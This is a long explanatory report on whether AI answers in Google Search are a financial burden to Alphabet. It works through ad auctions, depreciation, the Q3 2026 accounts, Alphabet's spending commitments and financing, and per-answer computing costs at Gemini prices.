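# The cost of AI search to Alphabet: what it spends, what it earns, and whether it is a burden

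## What was reported in October 2026, and how Google Search earns and spends money

Google Search is a web search engine run by Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. It is free to use, and Google earns money from ads beside and among the results. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), "Google Search and other" brought in $63.35 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion in revenue, or about half. This report calls that line "search revenue", though it also includes advertising on services such as Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. An ordinary search returns a ranked list of links and ads. Since 2023 Google has been adding AI-written text, which now appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries above or among the ordinary results, while AI Mode is a conversational version of search that answers in prose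 and takes follow-up questions.

In late October 2026, Martin Gerke argued on the German technology site Hardwareluxx that the growing use of AI in Google Search was causing Alphabet increasing economic difficulties. The headline of his article, *Alphabet verbrennt Milliarden*, translates as "Alphabet is burning billions: Google's AI is becoming a problem for its own business". TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* similarly described Google's AI search as struggling to make money.

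Alphabet published its quarterly report on 28 October. Search revenue had grown 12% from a year earlier, down from the 17% growth that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced in July. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that one reason Google gave was that searches in AI Mode bring in less advertising money. More cash left the company than came in for the second quarter in a row. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Warum ist die Google-Aktie abgestürzt?* reports that the share price then fell 12.6%.

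Gerke's headline combines two claims. The first is that Google spends more to produce an AI answer than a list of links, because the answer takes more computing. The second is that Google earns less from the search, because a user who reads an AI answer clicks on fewer or cheaper ads. Either could be true without the other, since AI answers might be expensive and still pay for themselves, or cost almost nothing and still reduce ad revenue. The remedies also differ, because better chips could lower computing costs but would not bring back lost ad clicks.

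Alphabet's net income fell 24% in the quarter. Xinhua attributed most of the fall to a change in the value of Alphabet's shareholdings, from a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier to a loss of $8.66 billion, so the fall is not strong evidence for the headline or either claim. Operating income, which excludes these gains and losses, rose 30%.

### How a search becomes revenue

Suppose a small search engine answers one million searches a year, and one of its users types "waterproof hiking boots".

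Many Google searches show no ads because nobody sees commercial value in them, according to AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again*. Someone who looks up the boiling point of water, for example, is not about to buy something. In the example of the small search engine, ads appear on 200,000 of its million searches, including the boot query. Advertisers most want to appear in product searches, according to Social Media Watchblog's *Zukunft der Suche*, and Google sells those ad slots by auction.

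Google runs the auction after a user enters a query and before the results page appears. Advertisers have said in advance which kinds of query they want and the most they will pay for a click. Google weighs each bid along with how likely users are to click the ad and how useful it is. The highest bid does not always win, because an ad that nobody clicks earns Google nothing.

Say shop A bids $2.00 and one user in ten would click its ad, while shop B bids $1.50 and one user in five would click. Showing A's ad is worth 20 cents on average and showing B's is worth 30, so B gets the top place. B pays only if the user clicks, and it pays roughly what it needs to stay ahead of A rather than its full bid. Here that is $1.00, because a one-in-five chance of $1.00 equals A's 20 cents.

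Alphabet reports two numbers from this process, paid clicks and cost-per-click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) quotes their definitions from the company's quarterly filing. Paid clicks are users' clicks on ads on Google's search pages, and also on Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Cost-per-click is the average revenue from each of those clicks. If the small search engine gets 40,000 paid clicks a year at an average of $1.00, its revenue is $40,000. Spread over a million searches, that is 4 cents of advertising revenue per search, a figure the trade calls monetisation.

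In the third quarter, Alphabet's paid clicks rose 8% and its cost-per-click rose 4%. Together these imply revenue growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12), which matches the growth in search revenue.

Google pays out part of this money as traffic acquisition costs. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* describes these as payments to the browser providers, mobile carriers, device makers and software developers that put Google's search in front of users, and to the owners of other sites that carry Google's ads. Suppose the small search engine pays a quarter of its revenue, $10,000, in these costs.

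An AI answer can change the result at several points in this chain. It can push ads down the page, leave less room for them, or satisfy users so that they click on nothing. It can also help Google by interpreting a long, vague question well enough to match it with an advertiser who would never have bid on those words. AdExchanger reported that AI was putting ads on searches that used to carry none.

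AI may also change how many searches people make. An incremental search is one that a user would not have made on Google without the AI feature. Suppose the small search engine adds an AI mode that handles 500,000 searches a year and earns 2 cents on each, half the usual rate. Revenue rises from $40,000 to $50,000 if all of these searches are incremental, but falls to $30,000 if they all replace ordinary searches. Average revenue per search drops in both cases, to 3.3 cents in the first and 3 cents in the second, so an outsider cannot tell from that drop alone whether the company gained or lost.

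### How computing costs reach the accounts

The serving cost of an answer is its share of the cost of the chips, electricity, building and network used to compute it. It excludes the cost of training the model. Alphabet pays for serving in large sums rather than per answer, and spends most of the money years before it serves the last answer that money covers.

The largest sums are capital expenditure, which is money a company spends on things it will use for years. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that about 60% of Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for the year was for servers and the rest for data centres and networking equipment. The small search engine buys $50,000 worth of servers and expects them to last five years. Its accountants charge a fifth of that, $10,000, against profit in each of the five years. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Electricity, repairs and network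 connections are running costs, which are charged in the year they occur. In this example, they come to $5,000.

Leaving out staff and taxes, the first year looks like this:

| | Profit | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Payments to browser makers and others | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Running costs | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Servers | −$10,000 (depreciation) | −$50,000 (purchase) |
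| Result | $15,000 | −$25,000 |

The bottom figure on the right is free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. The company has made a profit of $15,000 even though it has $25,000 less in the bank than when it started. If it buys nothing new in the next four years, it makes the same profit and takes in $25,000 of free cash flow each year, so both columns total $75,000 after five years.

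Press reports often blur this difference. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* that the large technology companies now spend more than they earn. Alphabet is spending more cash than it takes in, but it is still profitable. It had operating income of $40.58 billion in the same quarter in which Fortune's *google search* page listed its cash flow as staying "deep red". The phrase "burning billions" also refers to cash. Whether the billions are wasted or invested depends on what the servers earn later, which a single quarter's free cash flow does not show.

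It would also be a mistake to take comfort from the profit, because profit lags behind spending. If the small search engine buys another $50,000 of servers every year and its revenue stays the same, depreciation rises to $20,000 in the second year and $30,000 in the third, when the company loses $5,000. Profit also depends on how long the company expects its servers to last. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, treats the useful life of equipment as an estimate. If the small search engine had assumed two years instead of five, its depreciation would have been $25,000 and its first-year profit zero, with the same machines and users.

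Depreciation and running costs total $15,000, so the average search costs the small company 1.5 cents to serve. The example can now connect the two halves of Gerke's claim. A search in the company's AI mode earns 2 cents, or 1.5 cents after browser makers take their quarter. Each additional search therefore adds to profit if the AI answer costs 1 cent to compute, but loses money if it costs 3 cents, however popular the feature is.

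### AI in Google Search, 2023 to 2026

Google first showed AI answers in search at its developer conference in May 2023, under the name Search Generative Experience. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) described a single summarised "snapshot" with links to websites that supported it and the option to ask follow-up questions. Alphabet called it an experiment. Ordinary results appeared instantly, but the snapshot took seconds.

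Google had not worked out the advertising either. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, told Kahn that her team was trying ads in different positions around the snapshot and considering "native" ads inside it, which would raise the problem of showing users which part of an answer was paid for. Kahn thought the biggest issue was that Google did not know whether it could make as much from ads around AI text as from ordinary search. The revenue half of Gerke's claim is therefore at least three years older than his article, and Google went ahead without resolving the doubt. Pichai had already told Bloomberg in June 2023 that such answers would become part of the mainstream search experience.

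In May 2024 Google released its AI search summaries to the general public in the United States as AI Overviews. AI Mode followed in 2025 and had 75 million daily users by the third quarter of that year, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In May 2026 Pichai said that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users within a year. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, which quoted him, put AI Overviews at more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

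Since then Google has been merging its search features. In July, Pichai (2026) spoke of "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In September, Gerke reported in *Weniger organische Suchergebnisse* that Google was tying the two more closely together and showing fewer organic (unpaid) results. In November, Google redesigned its home page around AI functions and removed the classic search button, as Gerke reported in *Google schafft den klassischen Suchbutton ab*. Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search are becoming one product.

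That makes the claim harder to test over time. A user may read an AI Overview, ask a follow-up question in AI Mode, and click on an ad two questions later. Google presumably has a rule for deciding which kind of search earned the money. The more the kinds of search blend, the more any comparison of their earnings will depend on that rule.

### Evidence on cost and evidence on revenue

Alphabet's accounts give firm totals for capital expenditure, depreciation and free cash flow, but only for the whole company. S&P Global described the new capacity as serving Search, the Gemini AI models and Google Cloud, which rents computing to other firms, so the accounts provide little more than an upper limit on what AI search costs. Engineering estimates instead calculate the chip time and electricity used to produce one answer. This isolates search but requires assumptions about the model and what users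 ask. Those assumptions matter because questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional queries, according to Pichai in Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

The most solid figures on revenue are paid clicks and cost-per-click, but these too combine AI Mode, ordinary search and Gmail. Executives discuss AI Mode directly on earnings calls, but they choose what to disclose. Researchers outside the company can use experiments and tracking studies to record what people click when an AI answer appears, but they can't see what Google charged for the click.

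The evidence is weakest on incremental searches. In October 2025 Google said that its AI features were adding searches rather than replacing them, and a year later Pichai reported the fastest growth in queries in five years. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, contrasted that growth with the slower growth in revenue. Together, these facts could mean that Google is gaining extra searches of low value, but they fit about as well with users asking three questions in AI Mode where they used to make one valuable commercial search. Google could use its own records to tell which is happening. However, Silverio (2026) observed in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* that the company has released very little data on how AI has affected its search business.

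The share price is weak evidence for either half of the claim because it reflects what investors expect of Alphabet's costs and revenues together, including those from cloud computing. Rival AI search services help determine what Google's AI search should be compared with. Gerke's headline suggests a comparison with Google as it was before it added AI answers. But if users would have taken their questions to a chatbot anyway, Google could not have stayed as it was by leaving AI answers out.

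## What Alphabet's accounts show about AI spending

Gerke's "billions" are the whole company's cash outflows, so they include money spent on cloud customers, YouTube and research as well as on search. Alphabet reported them in an earnings release and a Form 10-Q, the longer quarterly report that listed US companies file with the securities regulator. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) quotes most of the third-quarter figures below from the release. Most of the second-quarter figures come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to June.

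| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 102.3 | 119.8 | 127.6 |
| Operating income | 31.2 | 40.8 | 40.6 |
| Net income | 35.0 | 112.2 | 26.5 |
| Cash from operations | 48.4 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 24.0 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −5.9 | −9.1 |

Alphabet's latest capital expenditure was $51,355 million, which some press reports shorten to $51.3 billion and others to $51.4 billion.

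### Why net income fell

Alphabet's operating income rose $9.3 billion from a year earlier, but its net income fell $8.5 billion, mainly because of its shareholdings. Alphabet has to report changes in their value even when it sells nothing. A $10.73 billion gain became an $8.66 billion loss, a swing of $19.4 billion, or about twice the rise in operating income.

At the end of June, Alphabet held at least $94.1 billion worth of shares in the rocket company SpaceX. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who called the loss "accounting noise" and attributed it to this stake. The effect was the opposite in the second quarter, when $98.0 billion of investment and other income raised net income to $112.2 billion, almost as much as the company's revenue. Neither that profit nor the later fall was due to AI search.

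Higher depreciation cannot explain why Alphabet's net profit was lower than in 2025, although some reports blamed AI. Telecompaper's *Google net profit falls in Q3 as AI costs mount* attributed the decline to the costs of AI investment as well as to investment losses. Depreciation was $8.37 billion, 49% or $2.8 billion more than a year earlier, and profit would have been higher without that increase. But Alphabet deducts depreciation before calculating operating income, and operating income still rose by 30%.

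Alphabet's results look weaker when compared with the previous quarter. Revenue rose by $7.8 billion between the second and third quarters, but operating income fell by $0.2 billion, so costs rose by slightly more than revenue. AI need not be the cause of that decline. According to Rijo, the third-quarter accounts include a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which is more than the fall in operating income.

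### Where the cash went

Free cash flow was $33.5 billion lower than a year earlier because capital expenditure rose by $27.4 billion and cash from operations fell by $6.1 billion.

Alphabet took in less cash even though its operating income rose, mainly because of working capital, the money a company has tied up in unsold goods, unpaid customer bills and similar items. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Inventory alone grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Much of this appears to be TPU systems, computers built around Google's own AI chips, which Google both uses and now sells to other companies. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account and translation of the earnings call on the NetEase news site, reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said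 signed contracts cover all of the TPU inventory. If he is right, most of that money should come back when Google delivers and bills for the machines.

Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, and its inventory grew by $3.2 billion in the quarter. Together these come to $8.4 billion, nearly as much as the $9.1 billion shortfall, and neither is related to answering searches. A defender of Alphabet could therefore say that the company would have roughly broken even that quarter without them.

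That defence applies to only one quarter, because the fine will not recur and Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to grow. The company kept its forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, more than double the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. It had spent $132.0 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months of the year. If operations bring in $42.3 billion in cash, as they did in the third quarter, capital expenditure will exceed that by $21 billion to $31 billion.

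Management has said only that spending will increase significantly again in 2027. Gerut gives a figure of $300 billion but doesn't attribute it to anyone, so it is safer to treat it as a market expectation than as the company's plan. Gerut adds that Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, would provide more detail in the fourth quarter.

Even these sums lag behind what Alphabet is installing, because capital expenditure in the cash flow statement counts purchases only when Alphabet pays for them. At the end of June it had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

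### From one quarter's purchases to a yearly cost

Very little of the $51.4 billion counts against profit straight away. Since 2023 Alphabet has assumed that its servers last six years, having previously assumed four, and it depreciates buildings over seven to 25 years. Alphabet's management plans to spend about 60% of the year's capital expenditure on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, which makes it possible to estimate the yearly cost of the third quarter's purchases. Assume 20 years for everything in the 40%:

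| | Purchase | Assumed life | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $30.8 billion | 6 years | $5.1 billion |
| Data centres and networks | $20.5 billion | 20 years | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $51.4 billion | | $6.2 billion |

So three months of spending adds about $6.2 billion a year to Alphabet's costs for the next six years, or $1.5 billion a quarter. (The components do not add up exactly because of rounding.) After that, the servers are fully depreciated and only the buildings still add to costs.

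Twenty years is a generous assumption, since network equipment and cooling systems wear out sooner than walls. Assuming ten years would raise the total to $7.2 billion. The assumption about servers matters more. If they lasted four years, as Alphabet used to assume, the total would be $8.7 billion, 40% more than in the table. Critics of AI spending therefore have a reasonable argument that Alphabet's reported profits may be too high. A six-year-old chip may still run, but Google may want to replace it earlier if new chips produce the same answers for a fraction of the electricity. In that case, today's depreciation is too low, which overstates profit.

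If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 with the same split, those purchases will lead to $24 billion of depreciation a year, or $6 billion a quarter. Part of this is already in the $8.4 billion charged in the third quarter, and depreciation on some older equipment will stop as it reaches the end of its assumed life. The rest will arrive gradually, because a company starts to depreciate a data centre only when it is ready for use. The $6 billion is about 15% of the third quarter's operating income. A growing company could absorb an extra cost that large, but it would be hard to absorb if revenue stalled.

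According to 网易's account of the call, management expects the return on invested capital to significantly exceed the cost of that capital over the full investment cycle. This forecast covers the whole company, so even if it comes true, AI search could still be one of Alphabet's poorer investments, offset by better returns from the cloud business.

### Commitments for later years

Alphabet has also signed contracts for spending that does not yet appear in its profit or cash flow. In the third-quarter 10-Q, Rijo found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that have not begun, and $98.5 billion of guarantees.

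Alphabet's purchase commitments stood at $811 billion at the end of June, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). That was almost $500 billion more than three months before, according to *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元* (华尔街见闻), a Chinese news item that draws on Bloomberg. The contracts cover chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences, so some of the money will go on video for YouTube or on chips that Google resells. Only $200.7 billion of the June total was short-term.

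The commitments overlap with the capital expenditure forecast, so adding the two would count some spending twice. When Google receives and pays for a server it had promised to buy, the price moves from commitments to capital expenditure. The commitments show how far Alphabet has limited its ability to cut spending. If AI search disappointed, the company could stop ordering equipment, but it would still owe money under the contracts it has signed. It could use many of the chips for other work, and the loss would depend on how much cloud customers still wanted them.

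The leases are for data centres and energy, and Alphabet will start to bear their cost when it takes over the sites. Alphabet may never have to pay the guarantees, which include promises to cover the bills of other companies' data centres if the tenants fail to pay. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's 2025 annual report, put the company's maximum exposure at $5.7 billion at the end of that year, for equipment that its future electricity suppliers were ordering. The newer figure also covers data centres, so the comparison is rough, but it still shows the direction of change.

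### How Alphabet finances the shortfall

Alphabet used to generate so much spare cash that it bought back its own shares, $28.3 billion worth in the first half of 2025. It has bought back none in 2026. Instead it has raised money from investors:

| $ billion | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New debt | 56.2 | 28.7 |
| New common shares | 30.5 | 12.4 |
| New preferred shares | 19.1 | – |

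These amounts add up to about $147 billion. Free cash flow over the same nine months was minus $4.8 billion, because a positive first quarter offset much of the later shortfall. Alphabet has therefore raised about thirty times what it needed to cover the gap so far. In the first half of the year it spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets and $22.1 billion on securities that do not trade on a market, mostly stakes in private companies. It kept much of the rest, and its cash and marketable securities rose from $126.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $242.5 billion in June, though $80.0 billion of the June figure was SpaceX shares that Alphabet could not yet freely sell.

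"Burning billions" therefore describes the direction of Alphabet's cash flow reasonably well, but the company has over $160 billion in other cash and securities and is not about to run out of money. The fundraising makes more sense as preparation for the larger shortfalls that the spending forecast implies.

Press figures on Alphabet's financing need some care. Gerut reports that Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion in equity, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet had received about $62 billion in cash from new shares by the end of September, so some of the announced money had apparently not arrived. Saran (2026), in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments*, reports that the company's debt rose from $16 billion to $100 billion. Long-term debt did reach $98.2 billion in June, roughly double the $46.5 billion at the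 end of 2025, so the $16 billion figure must date from earlier.

Alphabet's preferred shares pay 6.25% a year, which on $19 billion comes to about $1.2 billion. Alphabet also owes interest on its notes, some of which run until 2126. Companies subtract interest and preferred dividends after calculating operating income, so the 30% rise in operating income does not reflect the cost of financing the build-out.

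### Cloud's share of the spending

How much of all this belongs to search? Alphabet divides its business into segments and publishes the revenue and operating income of each. Google Services contains search, YouTube, advertising on other sites, subscriptions, the Google Play app shop and devices such as the Pixel phone. Google Cloud sells office software and TPU systems as well as renting out computing. The rest consists of Other Bets, a group of smaller ventures such as the driverless taxi firm Waymo, and costs that Alphabet holds at group level. In the third quarter of 2026 the results were:

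| | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth | Operating income ($ billion) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 96.3 | 11% | 39.2 | 40.7% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 36.2% |
| Other Bets, group-level costs and the rest | 0.6 | | −9.7 | |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 25% | 40.6 | 31.8% |

Rijo points out that Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded the operating income of Google Services by about $12.2 billion. However, this compares the whole company's equipment purchases with the profit of one part of it. A large share of those purchases must be for Cloud, whose revenue has doubled in a year. Cloud contributed about $15.6 billion of the $25.2 billion that Alphabet added to its quarterly revenue, while search contributed about $6.8 billion.

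Cloud also has a backlog of signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil, whose value rose from $513.9 billion in June to $561 billion in September. Alphabet expects to turn slightly more than 55% of this into revenue within 24 months. That averages about $39 billion a quarter from existing contracts, compared with Cloud's total revenue of $30.7 billion in the latest quarter. Google cannot fulfil these contracts without many more chips and buildings.

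The backlog is also uncertain. Google is a minority owner of one of the customers, the joint venture Crux AI, whose contract is worth $16.8 billion, and customers that run into trouble may be unable to honour their contracts. But this risk is separate from Gerke's worry. If Alphabet has built too much capacity for cloud customers, the billions it loses would not show whether AI answers ruin the economics of search.

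Cloud's profits also show that margins can rise during heavy AI spending. Its operating income tripled from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, and its margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. But Cloud charges customers for the computing they use, while Google Search provides answers for free and relies on ad clicks for revenue. Cloud's success shows that there is demand for the chips, but not whether AI Mode is a good use of them.

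### Why no published figure gives the cost of AI search

Search brings in about two-thirds of the revenue of Google Services, but Alphabet publishes no operating income for it. Alphabet reports computing costs only as part of its cost of revenues, which was $45.9 billion in the second quarter. That total includes depreciation, electricity and network capacity for the data centres, as well as traffic acquisition costs, payments to YouTube's content providers, the wages of support staff and the hardware inside the devices Google sells.

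A new US accounting rule will require Alphabet to give more detail about its expenses, starting with its annual report for 2027. Alphabet says companies will have to break their expense lines down into categories. This should help readers separate depreciation from wages, but it would not show the cost of AI Mode separately from that of other products, such as Google Maps.

Alphabet's executives mostly describe computing capacity as scarce. On the October call, Pichai said that usage of the new model Gemini 4 Argon had climbed 3.5 times as fast as that of Gemini 3 in its first week on Google's developer platform, despite limits on computing power. He also said that Google was working to add capacity for cloud customers. Alphabet expects to use more computing from outside suppliers in the fourth quarter, which would reduce Cloud's margin somewhat. The executives did not say in these remarks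 what share of capacity search uses, and management's 60:40 split covers what Alphabet buys rather than who uses it.

Because of the shortage, AI search also costs Google cloud sales, a loss that doesn't appear in Alphabet's accounts. If Google has spare chips, an extra answer in AI Mode costs little more than the electricity. If it has too few, the same answer uses a chip that a cloud customer would have paid for. Cloud makes about 36 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue, so computing that costs Google 64 cents sells for roughly a dollar. This is a rough guide, because Cloud's revenue includes office software and TPU sales. Still, it suggests that the revenue Google gives up to run AI search could be well above the cost it records.

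Even with full access to Google's records, people could disagree about how much search costs. In a hypothetical case, a group of servers costs $100 million a year. Search uses 40% of their capacity in the busiest hour of the day but only 20% on average, and cloud customers and model training use the rest. An accountant could charge search $20 million based on average use, or $40 million based on peak use, because Google had to buy enough servers for the peak. A manager might object that Google would have bought the same servers for its cloud customers anyway, so search costs almost nothing because it only uses them when they would otherwise be idle. Each answer is reasonable for some purpose. The most relevant cost for judging whether AI search is a burden is the one Google would avoid by switching the AI features off, which is also the hardest to find in a set of accounts.

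### What the totals still rule out

The accounts can at least limit the range of plausible answers. Alphabet charged $8.37 billion in depreciation in the third quarter but has not published the share attributable to AI features in search, so the next table uses a range of hypothetical shares.

| Assumed share of depreciation | Cost per quarter | As a share of search revenue | Effect on Google Services' margin |
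|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | 0.7% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | 1.3% | 0.9 points |
| 25% | $2.1 billion | 3.3% | 2.2 points |
| 100% | $8.4 billion | 13.2% | 8.7 points |

The last row is unrealistic because it leaves no servers for Cloud, YouTube, Gmail or research, but even then depreciation would take only 13 cents of each dollar of search revenue. Electricity, repairs and staff are additional costs, and depreciation will grow as equipment bought in 2026 enters service. With those reservations, the equipment costs in the accounts so far are too small to have made search as a whole unprofitable. They could easily be large enough to make some AI searches unprofitable, because some searches carry no ads and an average over all searches doesn't show this.

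If AI answers were expensive and brought in little, the operating margin of Google Services should fall. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported operating income of $33.5 billion for the segment on revenue of $87.1 billion, a margin of 38.5%. The 2026 margin of 40.7% looks like an improvement of about two points.

Fines distort this comparison too. The 2025 quarter included a European Commission fine of about $3.5 billion over Google's advertising technology, and the 2026 quarter included the $1.0 billion fine under the Digital Markets Act. If Alphabet charged both to Google Services, the margin without them fell from 42.5% to 41.7%. That drop equals about $800 million a quarter, or 1.3% of search revenue. It is a mild strain at most, and AI search is only one possible cause. However, savings in YouTube or staff costs could have offset a larger increase in the cost of search.

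A bigger change took place outside Google Services, where the combined total of Other Bets' loss and group-level costs grew from about $5.9 billion to $9.7 billion in a year. Alphabet records the development of its general AI models at group level, so Google Services, which runs AI Mode, does not bear the full cost of creating the Gemini models behind it. Training is separate from serving cost, and Google would develop Gemini for its cloud customers and its chatbot even if search did not use it. But the healthy margin of Google Services does not prove that AI search pays for itself, because part of the cost of its AI is recorded outside that segment.

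## What an AI answer costs to produce: estimates and measurements

Alphabet's accounts don't separate the cost of AI search from the company's other costs. Another way to estimate this cost is to price each computing step needed to produce a single answer.

### From a query to a list of links

Google does much of the work of an ordinary search before anyone types a query. Its software visits web pages, copies their text and builds an index that lists, for each word, the pages that contain it. When someone types "waterproof hiking boots", Google's computers look up the three words and rank the matching pages by relevance and quality. The index is spread across many machines, so one query uses many of them, but each for only a fraction of a second.

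Google has used AI in ranking for years. Those models are cheap to run compared with a chatbot because they score each page instead of generating text.

### From a question to an AI Mode answer

Suppose the user instead asks AI Mode, "Which waterproof hiking boots are best for wide feet and a week of wet walking in Scotland, for under $150?" There may be no single page that answers this, so Google's software splits the question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. One search might look for boots in wide sizes, another for reviews from people who walk on boggy ground, and a third for current prices. Each needs its own index lookup and ranking, so five searches cost roughly five times as much as one. Under Google's price list, developers who build Gemini into their own software likewise pay for each Google search, and one request to Gemini may lead to several.

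The software then gives Gemini the question, Google's own instructions and text from the pages it has found. Gemini works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a hundred tokens make about 75 words of English. The question about boots is about 30 tokens long, but ten extracts of 900 tokens each add 9,000. Gemini can process all these input tokens in parallel, which AI chips do efficiently.

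Writing the answer is slower than reading the prompt because the model generates one token at a time, using all the text so far to produce the next. A 450-word answer takes about 600 rounds, and in each round the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A token of output therefore costs more than a token of input. Google charges four to eight times as much per token for output, according to the prices in Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). (Morph sells software that chooses between AI models, and its page copies Google's list.) Many models also generate "thinking" tokens, working notes that the user may never see, and Google bills developers for these as output.

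The extra words in AI Mode's longer questions add almost nothing to the cost of an answer. Going from four words to twelve adds about 11 tokens, which cost 0.004 cents even at the price of Google's large Gemini 4 Argon model. Longer questions are expensive because they tend to need more searches, more pages, more thinking and a longer answer.

Images, speech and documents also add input. In February 2026, nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images, Pichai said in the *Q4 earnings call*. By October, one in five involved voice, images or documents, Kanchwala reported. An uploaded document can easily contain more tokens than all the web pages in the boot example. Google charges twice as much for audio input as for text on its small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model.

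### The cost of one answer

These steps lead to a simple formula:

serving cost = input tokens × cost per input token + output tokens × cost per output token + retrieval

Retrieval here means the searches that find the pages. The estimate for the boot question assumes 10,000 input tokens (the extracts, the question and Google's instructions) and 1,000 output tokens (600 for the answer and 400 for thinking). The next table applies the developer prices of three Gemini models to these token counts. For Argon, it uses the prices Google scheduled for 1 December 2026.

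| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (small) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | Gemini 4 Argon (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.25 | $0.75 | $4.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $1.50 | $3.75 | $20.00 |
| 10,000 input tokens | 0.25 cents | 0.75 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 1,000 output tokens | 0.15 cents | 0.38 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Total before retrieval | 0.40 cents | 1.13 cents | 6.0 cents |

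The same answer costs 15 times as much on the large model as on the small one. Input makes up more than half of the total cost in all three cases, even though each input token costs much less than an output token. An AI answer that draws on web pages therefore costs far more than a chatbot reply that takes only the question as input.

At list prices, retrieval costs even more. Google charges developers $14 per 1,000 searches after a free allowance, so five searches cost 7 cents. But developers can't easily get Google's search results elsewhere, so this price is probably a poor guide to what a search costs Google.

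Follow-up questions raise the cost further because the model needs the earlier conversation to interpret a question like "which of those come in green?" If a user asks two follow-ups, each adding 10,000 tokens of new material, and the software keeps everything from before, the input grows from 10,000 tokens to 21,000 and then 32,000. On Flash-Lite, the three answers cost 2.0 cents in total, compared with 1.2 cents for three unrelated questions.

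Google can avoid most of that increase by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Developers pay a tenth of the normal input price for these cached tokens on Flash-Lite. At that rate, the conversation costs about 1.3 cents, plus a storage fee.

These prices differ from Google's own costs because they include a margin and Google also uses them to attract customers. Until the end of November, Argon cost developers half as much as in the table, and Google's cost of running the model is unlikely to have doubled when the price did. Prices also depend on urgency. Google charges half the normal rate for batch jobs, which can wait until there is spare capacity, and Morph lists a priority service at about 1.8 times the normal rate. The same computation can therefore cost about 3.6 times as much at the highest rate as at the lowest. If Google at least covers its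 costs on batch jobs, those costs are no more than half the standard list price. Search users expect an answer within seconds, however, so Google can't hold their questions until it has spare capacity.

### What analysts expected in 2023

The idea that AI answers would be ruinously expensive dates from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. That February, John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. He didn't publish a calculation. He expected the cost to fall within a couple of years at worst.

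In the same article, Reuters reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google's annual expenses could rise by $6 billion by 2024 if AI wrote 50-word answers to half of its searches. The bank assumed that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches a year at about a fifth of a cent each. The increase works out at about 0.36 cents per AI answer.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, also arrived at 0.36 cents, by estimating how many Nvidia A100 chips ChatGPT needed. But its worst case was $36 billion a year, six times Morgan Stanley's figure. The difference came entirely from assumptions about how many searches Google handled and how many of them got an AI answer. SemiAnalysis assumed that Google handled 320,000 searches a second, or about 10 trillion a year, and would run ChatGPT on all of them. Reuters also quoted a much lower SemiAnalysis estimate of $3 billion, which allowed for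 Google's own chips and other savings.

Hennessy's multiple of ten is higher than these estimates imply. Adding 0.36 cents to an ordinary search that costs 0.2 cents makes it 2.8 times as expensive. People still cite the multiple, which may have been right for a long conversation with a large model, but it was a remark about the technology of early 2023, not a measurement of Google's costs.

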